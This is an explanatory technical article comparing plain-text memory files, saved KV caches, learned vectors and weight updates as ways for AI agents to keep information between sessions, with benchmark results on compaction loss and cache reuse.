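# Latent, compressed and learned memory as alternatives to plain-text memory in AI agents

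## How language models hold information and what agents keep between sessions

Agent memory is information an AI agent keeps from earlier work and uses in later work. An agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps. It reads an instruction, runs a command or edits a file, reads the result, and chooses the next action. A session is one continuous run of that loop. Most agents in use in 2026 carry information between sessions as text in notes and files, mainly because people can open and correct text and any model can read it. Researchers have built alternatives that store the model's own intermediate calculations, vectors that stand for a long passage, or changes to the model itself.

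Suppose a coding agent works on a web service on Monday and comes across three facts it will need on Thursday. First, the current release comes from a particular commit, a saved state of the project that the version-control system Git identifies by a hash, a string of 40 digits and letters. Second, the user dislikes a certain date-handling library and does not want it used again. Third, the team rejected a design that kept login data in the server's working memory, because the service runs on several machines and a user who reached a different one would have to log in again.

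These make different demands on a memory. The agent must recall the hash exactly, because one wrong character makes it useless. Each character can take 16 values, and knowledge of the language doesn't help predict which. The wording of the dislike hardly matters, but the agent has to act on this preference when nobody brings it up. The rejected design requires reasoning. If someone proposes on Thursday to keep the progress of file uploads in working memory, the agent should see that Monday's objection applies, although the new proposal never mentions logins.

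### Tokens, embeddings and weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and used a list of about 37,000 tokens for English–German translation. A common word usually takes one token, but a commit hash breaks into many short pieces because it contains no words.

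The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a vector of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which multiply them by large matrices. The numbers in those matrices and in the embedding table are the model's weights, also called parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token on its list. The software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

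Training stores general knowledge, such as Python syntax, in a model's weights. A person cannot look it up there as a separate entry, because training spreads it across weights that also serve many other purposes.

### Attention

Attention is the part of each layer that lets the calculation for one token draw on other tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with the key of each token it may draw on. The closer the match, the more of that token's value goes into the result. Vaswani and colleagues write this as

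$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices that hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $QK^{T}$ holds a score for each query-key pair. The softmax function turns a row of scores into positive shares that add up to one by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Multiplying the shares by $V$ gives an average of the values, weighted by those shares. If a query scores 4, 1 and 1 against three keys, the shares are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the result is mostly the first token's value.

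Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer vectors tend to give larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are so small that the model barely learns.

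Averaging also blurs information, so the original transformer runs eight parallel attention calculations in each layer, which lets different ones pick out different things. Every token in the text has its own key and value, and a sharp match can retrieve one value almost unmixed. This is how a model can copy a string it has just read, such as the commit hash.

### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

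The models that agents use have causal attention, meaning that each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. Adding text at the end therefore doesn't change the keys and values of the tokens before it, so the software that runs the model keeps these keys and values in a KV cache for reuse. The cache can take up tens of gigabytes for a long request to a large model.

A model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, it processes the whole input in parallel. It looks up the embeddings, computes queries, keys and values for each token, and caches the keys and values of every layer (*From Attention to Disaggregation*, 2025). During decoding, it writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token attends to the whole cache and adds its own key and value. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of how serving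 systems manage these caches, explains that processing power usually limits prefill, which involves a great deal of arithmetic at once. A decoding step involves little arithmetic but has to fetch the entire cache from memory. For an input of $S$ tokens and a reply of $T$ tokens, decoding reads $TS + T(T-1)/2$ cached positions in total, or about 100 million for an input of 100,000 tokens and a reply of 1,000.

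Prefill takes more computation per token as the text grows. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) approximates the work for the token at position $i$ as $c_{\text{fixed}} + c_{\text{attn}}(i+1)$. The first term is the same for every token, and the second grows with the number of preceding tokens.

This matters for agents because they send their history repeatedly. Fan and colleagues analyzed 665,186 requests from the coding agents Claude and Codex across 8,041 sessions, or about 83 per session. The median request had about 132,000 input tokens. Most of an agent's request usually repeats the previous one, so servers keep the KV cache after a reply ends and reuse it when the next request begins with the same text. This is called prefix caching. *Tutti* (2026), a paper on storing these caches on solid-state disks, puts the saving at up to about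 90 percent of the cost per token. The match must be unbroken from the first token because, in every layer after the first, a token's key and value depend on the tokens before it. Changing one early word therefore invalidates the cache for all later text.

### What survives the end of a session

The context window is the text a model can read at once, measured in tokens. Li and colleagues note that it has grown from one or two thousand tokens in early GPT-style models to 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3.1. Several current Claude models accept a million. In a coding agent, the window holds the user's instructions, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands and its own replies.

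Even a large context window fills up. When it does, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, performs compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also rereads up to five files it used in the session, choosing the most recently changed, but restores only the location of any file over 5,000 tokens. Instructions it loaded during the session for one part of the project go into the summary with everything else. A hash that appeared only in the conversation is lost unless the summary reproduces it.

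Repeated compaction makes such losses more likely. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes an agent that has 50 exchanges a day and has summarized its history three times by the end of a week. A first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may survive the first summary but be lost by the third. Du gives no measurements for this illustration but says it resembles faults reported in deployed assistants.

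A language model with fixed weights retains nothing from a session after it ends unless something outside the model saves it. The model's probabilities for the next token depend only on its weights and the text in the context window. If Thursday's session opens with the same text as Monday's, the model computes the same probabilities, whatever happened in between. Prefix caching doesn't change this, because a server reuses a cache only when the new request contains the text that produced it. Du gives the example of a debugging assistant without memory that rediscovers the layout of a codebase every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

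Claude Code handles this problem with text. Each session starts with an empty context window, into which the program loads what Anthropic describes as two kinds of memory: CLAUDE.md files, which contain instructions written by users, and notes that Claude writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences. If Monday's hash, dislike and objection are in those files, they are in the window on Thursday. The model itself has not changed, and it reads the notes as it would read any other text.

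### Changing the weights

The other way to make Thursday's model differ from Monday's is to train it. Training computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text, and the gradient, which gives, for each weight, which direction of change would raise the loss and how quickly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new text. A developer could fine-tune a model on the transcript of Monday's session, and it would then assign higher probability to what the transcript contains. But the model uses the same weights for everything else it does, so storing new material can damage old abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

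Full fine-tuning also produces a complete new set of weights each time, which would be a very expensive way to keep notes on one user. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much smaller form for the change. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is very small. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with $r = 4$ adjusts 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so the model at first behaves as before. Gradient descent then changes only $A$ and $B$.

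The pair of matrices is called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA adapter, and a developer can store it in its own file and load or remove it as needed. Hu and colleagues cut the stored result of adapting GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapted versions need about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. In their tests, quality matched or exceeded that of full fine-tuning. The tests covered tasks such as turning questions into database queries and summarizing conversations, so they don't show how well an adapter holds a single arbitrary string.

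### Where a memory can live

Monday's information can therefore reach Thursday's session in four ways. A program can write it to a file and put the file's text into the context window. It can save Monday's KV cache to disk and reload it, so the model doesn't have to repeat the prefill. It can compress the session into a short series of learned vectors and put them where word embeddings would normally go. Gist tokens, which a model learns to produce as a substitute for a long prompt, work this way. Finally, the program can train the model on the session and keep the new weights or an adapter.

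*Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), sorts memory methods into three forms. Token-level memory, which includes memory files, consists of separate, explicit units that a person or a program can read and change one by one. Parametric memory is stored in the model's original parameters or in added ones, such as a LoRA adapter. Latent memory is held in the model's internal representations and includes both the saved KV cache and learned vectors. The survey divides latent memory methods into those that reuse keys and values unchanged, those that prune or merge them, and those that generate new vectors with a trained module.

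The survey also matches token-level memory to legal records and other material that may need auditing, parametric memory to style and general skill, and latent memory to small devices and agents that work with images as well as text. Hu and colleagues present these as idealized pairings, not as test results.

Information stored in latent form can still be lost when a session ends. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* that weights persist between sessions, while systems normally discard hidden states and KV caches. A cache becomes agent memory only when a system deliberately saves it for later work. The 2025 survey makes a similar distinction, excluding techniques that only help a model handle a longer input.

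Researchers classify some designs differently. In Titans, a small network changes its own weights while the main model reads. MemoryLLM keeps a pool of memory vectors in each layer and updates it as new text arrives. The 2025 survey counts both as latent because the main model receives a set of vectors. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts both as parametric because the information is stored in the parameters of a memory module. Huang and colleagues put MemoryLLM under parametric memory and Titans under latent states and caches. Naming the mechanism avoids this disagreement. A small network like the one in Titans is a neural memory, and updating weights by gradient descent while a model is in use is test-time training. In such a design, the main model's weights stay fixed, and Monday's hash, if the system retains it at all, is stored in the changed weights of the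 small network.

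## The case for notes, files and logs in plain text

The main argument for keeping an agent's memory as text is that people can read and correct it with tools they already have. An ordinary search command can find a commit hash in a million lines of logs. Git can show who changed a note and restore the earlier version. A team that switches models can also give its notes to the new one, whereas a saved KV cache is usable only by the model that computed it. *Agent memory*, the Agentic AI Foundation's overview of memory designs, gives the example of AGENTS.md, a file where coding agents can expect to find a project's build commands, tests and conventions.

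Supporters of text memory also expect it to become more valuable as models improve. More capable models are better at deciding what to write down, searching memory and using what they read, so old files can become more useful without anyone changing them.

### From log to loaded text

According to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), the central difficulty is that an agent has to decide what to remember before it knows what will come next. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean account of the study, describes four layers of text. Transcripts are the raw log of requests, actions and results. Notes hold the observations, rules and plans that the agent judged important. A wiki gathers what the agent knows about each topic on linked pages. The fourth layer is a short text that goes into the context window at the start of every session.

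The three facts from Monday's session would suit different layers. The log contains the commit hash even if the agent never noted it. A wiki page on the service's design can record why the team rejected keeping login data in working memory, and the agent could find that page when answering a later question about uploads. The user's dislike of the date library belongs in the text loaded at the start, because an agent about to use the library has no reason to search for opinions about it.

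The machinery for plain-text memory is simple. *Memory tool*, Anthropic's developer guide, describes commands that let Claude view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a memory directory. The developer's own software carries out these commands, so the developer controls where the files are stored. To replace a passage, Claude must quote the old wording exactly, and the edit fails if that wording is missing or appears more than once. Claude's standard instructions are to check the directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context window could be reset at any moment. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends using the first session to set up a progress log and a list of features. In each later session, Claude should read both first and update the log before finishing.

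The text an agent loads in every session has to stay short. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's study, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main notes file, MEMORY.md, which serves as an index to the rest. Loaded text uses tokens in every session, and any mistake in it affects every session. Claude also follows long instruction files less reliably than short ones.

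Between sessions, a model can review the logs and notes to correct errors, merge duplicates and decide what belongs in the index. Anthropic and others call this "dreaming". It resembles sleep-time compute, an idea from researchers at the agent company Letta and at UC Berkeley, in which a model uses idle time to reorganize material it already has. jc-aiwiki's *memory and dreaming self learning agents talk*, a set of notes on an Anthropic presentation, compares dreaming to building a search index, because one agent does the work in advance and every agent that reads the store benefits.

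### What Anthropic's experiments found

Anthropic defines memory narrowly, as what Claude learns from experience and keeps between sessions. This excludes changes to the model's weights, learning within a single conversation, and compaction. The experiments therefore compare text memories with one another or with no memory, but not with latent memory or training.

In one experiment, Claude models played the game *Pokémon Red* with a folder of notes they could read and edit. 机器之心 reports that after about 10,000 steps the older Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge, the game's marker of progress. It had created a file for each battle, item and character. These records kept going out of date, and it once spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a top-level file with its goals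 and its rules for using memory, and had won four badges. It recorded plans and tested rules but not its money or position, which the screen shows. For example, after seven failed attempts to catch one easy Pokémon, it noted that changing the timing of its button presses had worked at once.

*8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) concludes that agents should store what is hard to rediscover. That is sensible advice, but the Pokémon runs don't measure how much it helps, because Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have played better whatever notes it kept.

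A database task gives a cleaner measurement, because each model did it with and without memory. Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database, saw the correct answer after each one, and could leave notes for the next session. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 5 was the first model to turn most of its notes into rules, with the evidence for each one. In PyTorchKR's table of the results, memory raised the average score of the newer Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838. Opus 5 rose from 0.564 to a similar score, so memory added more for the older model. The notes improved from one model to the next, but a model that scores higher without memory has less room to gain from them.

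The Pokémon experiment also shows how a wrong note can mislead an agent. Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. It wrongly noted that a nearby building, which it used as a landmark, stood on the eastern side. It therefore concluded that it had already crossed the mountain, marked the task as done, and fell down a one-way ledge onto the road it had come by. In the run that kept this note, 机器之心 reports, Claude fell back three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic also ran the dreaming process on the same folder. Claude compared the note with the transcript, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected version, it walked back to Mt. Moon and reached the city. This is a single case, but it shows why the log matters, since Claude would have had nothing to check its note against without the transcript.

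An agent can do worse with notes that are never corrected than with no notes at all. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

The largest experiment used about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Over 128 sessions, agents running on Opus 5 explored the files and built a wiki. Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the company and scored the answers against a list of criteria. With search alone, Claude met 53 percent of the criteria. With search and the finished wiki, it met 61 percent and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. With the wiki alone, it met only 48 percent, up from 13 percent after the first two sessions. The eight-point gain was measured on just 25 questions, and the token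 savings don't account for the 128 sessions it took to build the wiki.

A wiki seems to help most when an answer is spread over several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which needed several files, Claude scored 87 percent with a wiki and 73 percent with search alone. The wiki brought no clear improvement on a task where a search could usually find the answer in one file. For one set of ten documents, Claude wrote a wiki 1.77 times as large as the originals.

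### Searching the raw log

Kumar (2026), writing for the company Hatchery, argues in *The bitter lesson for agent memory* that an agent might not need notes at all if strong models are good at searching. Kumar reports that an agent that can search its own event log and query it in SQL, a database language, matches or beats specialized memory systems on all major memory benchmarks. The reported results improve with stronger models, and dreaming adds nothing on those models. Kumar's explanation is that every summary discards something before anyone knows the question, while an agent that searches the log can wait for the question before deciding what to leave out. Hatchery still sees a use for summaries and indexes that the agent derives from the log without altering it.

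These are a vendor's claims about its own approach, and they seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a wiki improved on search. But the tasks differ, since Hatchery's agent searched a record of its own past, while Anthropic's had to find its way through another company's documents.

On software tasks, however, theahura (2026) reported in *Agentics* that letting agents search their old transcripts brought no benefit, as long as they had other sources of context. Because theahura's company had built a product on the opposite belief, the finding is unlikely to be wishful thinking. A finished codebase already contains the outcome of most earlier sessions, whereas a benchmark about past conversations tests for information recorded nowhere else.

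Search also has to find the right entry. Lorica describes an agent framework tested on Continual-ARC, a benchmark that measures whether agents improve with experience. The framework had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it picked six memory entries before receiving each task. The correct rule was among them on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it could have helped.

### The cost of reading again

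Supporters of other kinds of memory object that a model has to process text again each time the text returns to the context window. In *KV-LTM*, Kfir and Kfir (2026) propose saving each session's KV cache. They write that a personal assistant with months of conversations must either reread everything, which is slow and expensive, or select a part and risk missing the evidence.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put the cost of one question at $0.57 when the prompt contains 7,000 facts, compared with $0.002 when a program looks up the one relevant fact. Even a 90 percent saving from prefix caching would leave the larger figure at about $0.06. The cheaper method also uses text, stored in a database, so the comparison is stronger evidence against rereading every fact than against storing memory as text.

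Kfir and Kfir also propose keeping the original text as the memory of record. It takes precedence over any copy that differs from it, and the system returns to it whenever a cache expires or the model changes.

### What summaries and extracted facts lose

The other objection is that text memories drop details. Codex and Gemini CLI typically compact their context into summaries, as Claude Code does, and a control experiment in *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) traces an agent's error to information lost this way. *KVMem* (2026) explains why no summarizer can fully prevent such losses. Let $C(H)$ be the summary of a history $H$. Since a summary is shorter than the history, there can be two different histories with

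$$C(H_1)=C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2$$

If two histories produce the same summary, a model given only the summary cannot distinguish them. When the histories differ only in one character of a commit hash, the model cannot recover the correct hash. The same is true of any compact form that discards information, including a set of learned vectors.

To measure how much summarizing loses, Zahn and Chana had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduce 2,000 invented facts about drugs, totaling 111,000 characters, to a summary of about 3,000 characters. Claude then answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 12. The summary probably lost more than the 60 percent of facts this result suggests, since keeping 40 percent would mean fitting 800 facts into fewer than four characters each.

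Their test of repeated compaction is closer to how agents are used in practice. They scattered 20 project decisions through an 88-turn conversation. The decisions included a client's veto of the Redis database and a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. On average, 91 percent of the decisions survived one round of summarizing, 62 percent survived two and 46 percent survived three. Claude didn't detect these losses and continued confidently, breaking rules that the summaries had dropped.

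With the full conversation in its context window, Claude kept all 20 decisions. It also recalled 99 to 100 percent of the drug facts, even when 7,000 of them, unsummarized, filled almost the whole window. But GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, failed completely at 3,000 facts. Zahn and Chana propose storing each fact with its source as a separate database entry, which preserved everything in their tests.

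*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) separates the effect of rewriting memory from the effect of limited space. An agent read a long document containing twelve facts and compacted its memory at intervals. When each summary overwrote the previous memory, the agent recalled 33 to 56 percent of the facts at the end. When it could retrieve the original passages, it recalled about 95 percent, regardless of how often it compacted.

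Extracting facts from a conversation causes similar losses. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) tested this on LongMemEval-S, part of a benchmark by Wu et al. (2025). It has 500 questions, each with its own chat history of about 115,000 tokens across many sessions. The questions test whether a system can find a detail, combine information from several sessions, notice that a fact has changed, reason about dates, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer.

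One study compared versions of a system that differed only in what they stored. One version kept the conversation word for word in pieces of 512 characters. In the other, a model extracted typed items such as decisions, reminders and key facts. The same software searched both stores, and the same model answered the questions. The verbatim version got 67.4 percent of the questions right, and the extracted version got 45.4 percent. The gap was widest on questions about single details, where the verbatim version scored 84.7 percent and the extracted version 50.7 percent. Giving the extracted version more items to read raised its overall score only to 47.4 percent. Storing both forms together scored 64.6 percent, which was not significantly below verbatim text alone.

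In An's example, a summary turns the instruction "Please use type hints everywhere" into a preference for type hints, losing the word "everywhere", which set the scope of the rule. On LoCoMo, another conversation benchmark, An deleted random words from the verbatim pieces, and accuracy fell steadily from 43.9 percent with the whole text to 9.0 percent when a fifth of it remained.

The losses come from rewriting text and throwing the original away. Text as a medium can't explain the difference between An's two stores, because both contained text. An agent that keeps its logs can still write notes and wiki pages, and can check the logs when a note leaves something out. Anthropic's merger experiments fit this account. When several agents summarized contract terms in a shared table and overwrote one another's work, Claude's briefs covered only 41 of 57 contract facts. 机器之心 reports that coverage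 improved after each contract got its own page with the terms quoted word for word.

Storing everything verbatim has drawbacks. On LoCoMo, An's verbatim version cost 65 percent more per question, although the cost per correct answer was almost the same. It also correctly declined to answer only 6.5 percent of the 446 questions that had no answer in the conversation, compared with 15 percent for extracted facts, because a search of the full text usually turns up something that looks like an answer.

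## The case for saving the model's own attention state

If an agent saved a session's KV cache, it would avoid the repeated prefill that text memory requires. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats this cache as an associative memory, in which a key retrieves the value stored with it. The cache covers every token, so nobody would have to decide in advance which parts of a session matter.

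### Looking up old keys and values

Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022), in *Memorizing Transformers*, gave a language model an external store of keys and values from text it had read earlier. In one of its upper layers, the model searches this store for the keys closest to the current token's query. It attends only to those few matches, so the store can be much larger than the context window. The layer also performs ordinary attention over the recent text, and a learned gate mixes the two results:

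$$V_a = g\,V_m + (1-g)\,V_c, \qquad g=\sigma(b_g)$$

$V_m$ is the result from the store and $V_c$ is the result from the recent text. Each of the layer's parallel attention calculations, called heads, learns its own number $b_g$, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a share $g$ between 0 and 1. A head with $g$ near 1 relies almost entirely on the store.

The store improved the model's predictions on web pages, mathematics papers and other long texts. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, kept falling as the store grew to 262,000 tokens. A model with a store could match an ordinary model with five times as many parameters. These tests measured how well the model predicted long documents and did not test whether a store helps an agent use experience from earlier days in its later work.

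Wu and colleagues also found that stored keys gradually stopped matching the model's new queries, because its weights kept changing during training. This problem affects every later version of the idea.

Later systems saved whole caches, which requires no lookup layer inside the model. Kfir and Kfir name Cache-Augmented Generation as the closest forerunner of their design. That earlier method computes the cache once for a fixed collection of documents, then adds each new question at the end. The collection has to fit in one context window.

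### Restoring a session

KV-LTM, which Kfir and Kfir proposed in November 2026, applies the same method to a personal assistant that accumulates sessions for months. When a session ends, the model that will later read it prefills the full transcript, and the system saves the resulting cache with the text and a record of the model's version and settings. When the user asks a question, the system loads a temporary copy of the cache and adds the question after it, so the model only has to prefill the question before it starts to answer.

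In principle, this gives exactly the same result as reading the session's text again, because causal attention keeps the question from changing the session's keys and values in any layer. For a session $S$ of $N$ tokens and a question $q$,

$$KV(S \,\Vert\, q)_{1:N} = KV(S)$$

where $\Vert$ means that one text follows the other. The question's tokens meet the same keys and values either way, so the model computes the same probabilities for its answer.

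The equality holds only if the weights and every token before the question are identical, including any instructions that preceded the session. If the saved tokens occupied positions 0 to $N-1$, the question must begin at position $N$. The attention masks and position settings must also match. The system must restore the saved numbers in the form in which the model computed them, so storing them at lower precision to save space breaks the equality. Hardware can also round differently from one run to the next, so Kfir and Kfir plan to test whether a restored cache behaves the same in practice.

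A restored cache is therefore only as good as the text it came from. A model that overlooks a detail in the middle of a long transcript will also overlook it in the cache. The restored session also takes up as much of the context window as its text would. The model can copy the commit hash from Monday's session, but the user's dislike of the date library affects Thursday's work only if the system loads that session.

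Evidence on how well models answer from a full history is mixed. On 97 questions from LongMemEval, GPT-4o scored 0.918 with the history in its context window, while ChatGPT, running the same model with its own memory feature, scored 0.577. But Kfir and Kfir also cite a test by Zep, which sells a memory system. In that test, Zep's retrieval scored 71.2 percent and GPT-4o with the full history scored 60.2 percent. The 97 questions came with histories of three to six sessions, while the histories in Zep's test averaged about 115,000 tokens, so giving the model the full history may work best when the history is short.

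### Why joined caches are only approximate

An agent often needs several old sessions or notes at once. Suppose it has separate caches for Monday's and Tuesday's sessions, each computed as if nothing came before it. If the system puts Tuesday's cache after Monday's, Tuesday's tokens have the wrong positions. This is easy to fix in the many current models that mark a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that depends on the position, because software can move a passage by rotating its keys again.

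The missing attention between the sessions is harder to repair. Tuesday's keys and values should reflect what the model had read in Monday's session, but the model computed them without it. *QCFuse* (2026) writes this as

$$KV^{\text{PIC}}(C) \neq KV^{\text{Full}}(C)$$

where $C$ is the combined text, the left side is the cache assembled from separate pieces and the right side is the cache from a full prefill.

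*CacheBlend* (Yao, Ray and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with a question about how many more World Cup goals Lionel Messi scored than Cristiano Ronaldo. The model received one passage about each player. It answered correctly after a full prefill, but when the two passages' caches were computed separately, its response rambled and never reached the answer, even with the caches at the right positions. In the paper's tests, the loss in quality grew as questions drew on more passages.

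CacheBlend recomputes only the tokens that the missing attention affects most. It processes every token in the first layer and compares the new keys and values with the saved ones. Tokens that differ greatly in one layer tend to differ greatly in the next, so CacheBlend recomputes only those tokens in later layers and narrows the selection as it goes. Recomputing about 15 percent of the tokens per layer is usually enough, because most tokens attend only weakly to other passages.

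The repair can happen while the cache is still loading. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a 4,000-token text, recomputing 15 percent of the tokens takes 3 milliseconds per layer, while reading a layer's cache from a solid-state disk takes 16. For a 70-billion-parameter model, recomputing takes 7 milliseconds per layer and loading takes 4, so the repair adds some delay.

Yao and colleagues tested CacheBlend on question answering and summarization with three open models. The first token of the reply arrived 2.2 to 3.3 times sooner than after a full prefill. Scores for overlap with a reference answer, measured from 0 to 1, fell by at most 0.01 to 0.03. Joining the caches without the repair gave scores 0.15 to 0.35 lower than CacheBlend's.

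### Agent notes and changing memories

*AgentKVShift* (Pandey, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that CacheBlend does much worse on the notes that agents keep. The tests used memory systems in which a language model adds summaries, keywords and tags to stored conversations or organizes them in a graph. When such a note appears in a new context, the correct keys for all its tokens differ from the saved ones by roughly the same vector. CacheBlend corrects only the tokens it recomputes, so the error remains in the rest.

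AgentKVShift recomputes a small sample of each note's tokens and averages the difference between their new and saved keys. It then corrects the saved key of every other token $j$:

$$K_j^{\text{corr}} = K_j^{\text{reuse}} + w_j\,\hat{\mu}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the average difference. The weight $w_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for tokens whose saved keys had larger errors in the first layer. The method corrects values in the same way.

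On the conversation benchmark LoCoMo, a 3-billion-parameter model that fully processed its notes scored 0.339 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. When each method recomputed 10 percent of the tokens, AgentKVShift scored 0.319 and CacheBlend scored 0.178. CacheBlend caught up with full processing only when it recomputed about half the tokens. At 10 percent, AgentKVShift typically made prefill 2 to 3.5 times faster, but it was slightly slower than a full prefill for a single short request to the small model.

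Pandey and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter model on AMA-Bench, which asks about records of agents' work in areas such as software and web browsing. They recomputed 30 percent of the tokens, which reduces the speedup to about 1.5 times. Accuracy on recall questions fell only from 28.7 percent with full prefill to 27.9 percent. It fell more on questions about cause and effect, which require evidence from several notes (from 27.7 to 21.8 percent), and on questions about how a situation had changed (from 25.2 to 18.2 percent). The missing attention between notes is the more likely cause of these larger drops, because the full prefill used the same notes and the same model. Pandey and colleagues instead suggest that such questions depend more on the agent's reasoning process than on the cache.

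Some memories also change while the agent is using them. When a household robot takes the milk from the table, its entries for the milk and the table both go out of date, and ordinary prefix caching must discard everything after the first changed entry. *KEEP* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) handles this by sorting entries by how often they change. It caches a group of related entries together if none has changed for ten steps, which preserves the attention among them. It gives each entry in a changing group its own cache, so an edit to one doesn't affect the others.

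KEEP also chooses what to recompute according to the robot's current task. If the task involves a locked door, the attention scores lead from the door to the entry for the key, and from there to the table where the key lies. KEEP then recomputes the entries along this chain. Yang and colleagues compared the methods on ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, using models with 14 and 32 billion parameters:

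| Method | Tasks completed, 14B | Time to first token, 14B | Tasks completed, 32B | Time to first token, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prefill | 44.63% | 0.410 s | 45.81% | 1.213 s |
| Joined caches, no repair | 34.41% | 0.210 s | 35.72% | 0.602 s |
| CacheBlend | 39.36% | 0.363 s | 41.37% | 1.209 s |
| KEEP | 44.30% | 0.236 s | 45.50% | 0.635 s |

KEEP completed almost as many tasks as full prefill in a little over half the time. The paper's headline 2.68x speedup applies to the larger model with 40 memory entries in its prompt. CacheBlend saved almost no time on the larger model because it divides memory into fixed blocks and must recompute the rest of a block after each edit.

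### How large a saved cache is

In a standard transformer, each token takes up

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times L \times H_{kv} \times d_{\text{head}} \times b$$

The 2 counts the key and the value, $L$ is the number of layers, and $H_{kv}$ is the number of heads that have their own keys and values. Each key or value contains $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers of $b$ bytes. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 such heads and 128 numbers per head, and it normally uses 2 bytes per number:

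$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

Kfir and Kfir put plain text at about 4.5 bytes per token, so this cache is roughly 29,000 times as large as the text. If a 40-character commit hash breaks into 25 tokens, its keys and values take up 3.3 megabytes. Fan and colleagues found that the median coding request was 132,000 tokens, which would need about 17 gigabytes.

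The size depends heavily on the model's design. Kfir and Kfir calculated a year of storage for a user whose assistant handles 30,000 tokens a day:

| Model | Bytes per token | One year of caches |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31,104 | 0.34 TB |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,344 | 0.63 TB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 1.44 TB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 327,680 | 3.59 TB |

The text itself would take up about 49 megabytes. DeepSeek's model needs the least space of the four because each layer stores one shorter vector per token and derives the keys and values from it. Kimi Linear, which has 48 billion parameters, stores even less per token. Only 7 of its 27 layers store anything for each token, at 8,064 bytes in total, while the other 20 keep a fixed-size state that Kfir and Kfir estimate at 21 megabytes per session. This saves a lot of space in long sessions, but a fixed-size state can't hold every token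 separately. Other researchers train models to produce much shorter caches, which also don't keep a separate entry for each token.

### Searching months of sessions

A year of caches won't fit in one context window, so KV-LTM runs the user's question on each saved session separately. For every session, the model writes either a short answer with dated quotations or a note that it found nothing relevant. A final step combines the results without favoring an old fact over the newer one that replaced it just because the old one appears in more sessions. If the answer depends on comparing details across sessions, the system prefills the relevant sessions together from their original text. Kfir and Kfir avoid joining the saved caches for this because the result would be inexact.

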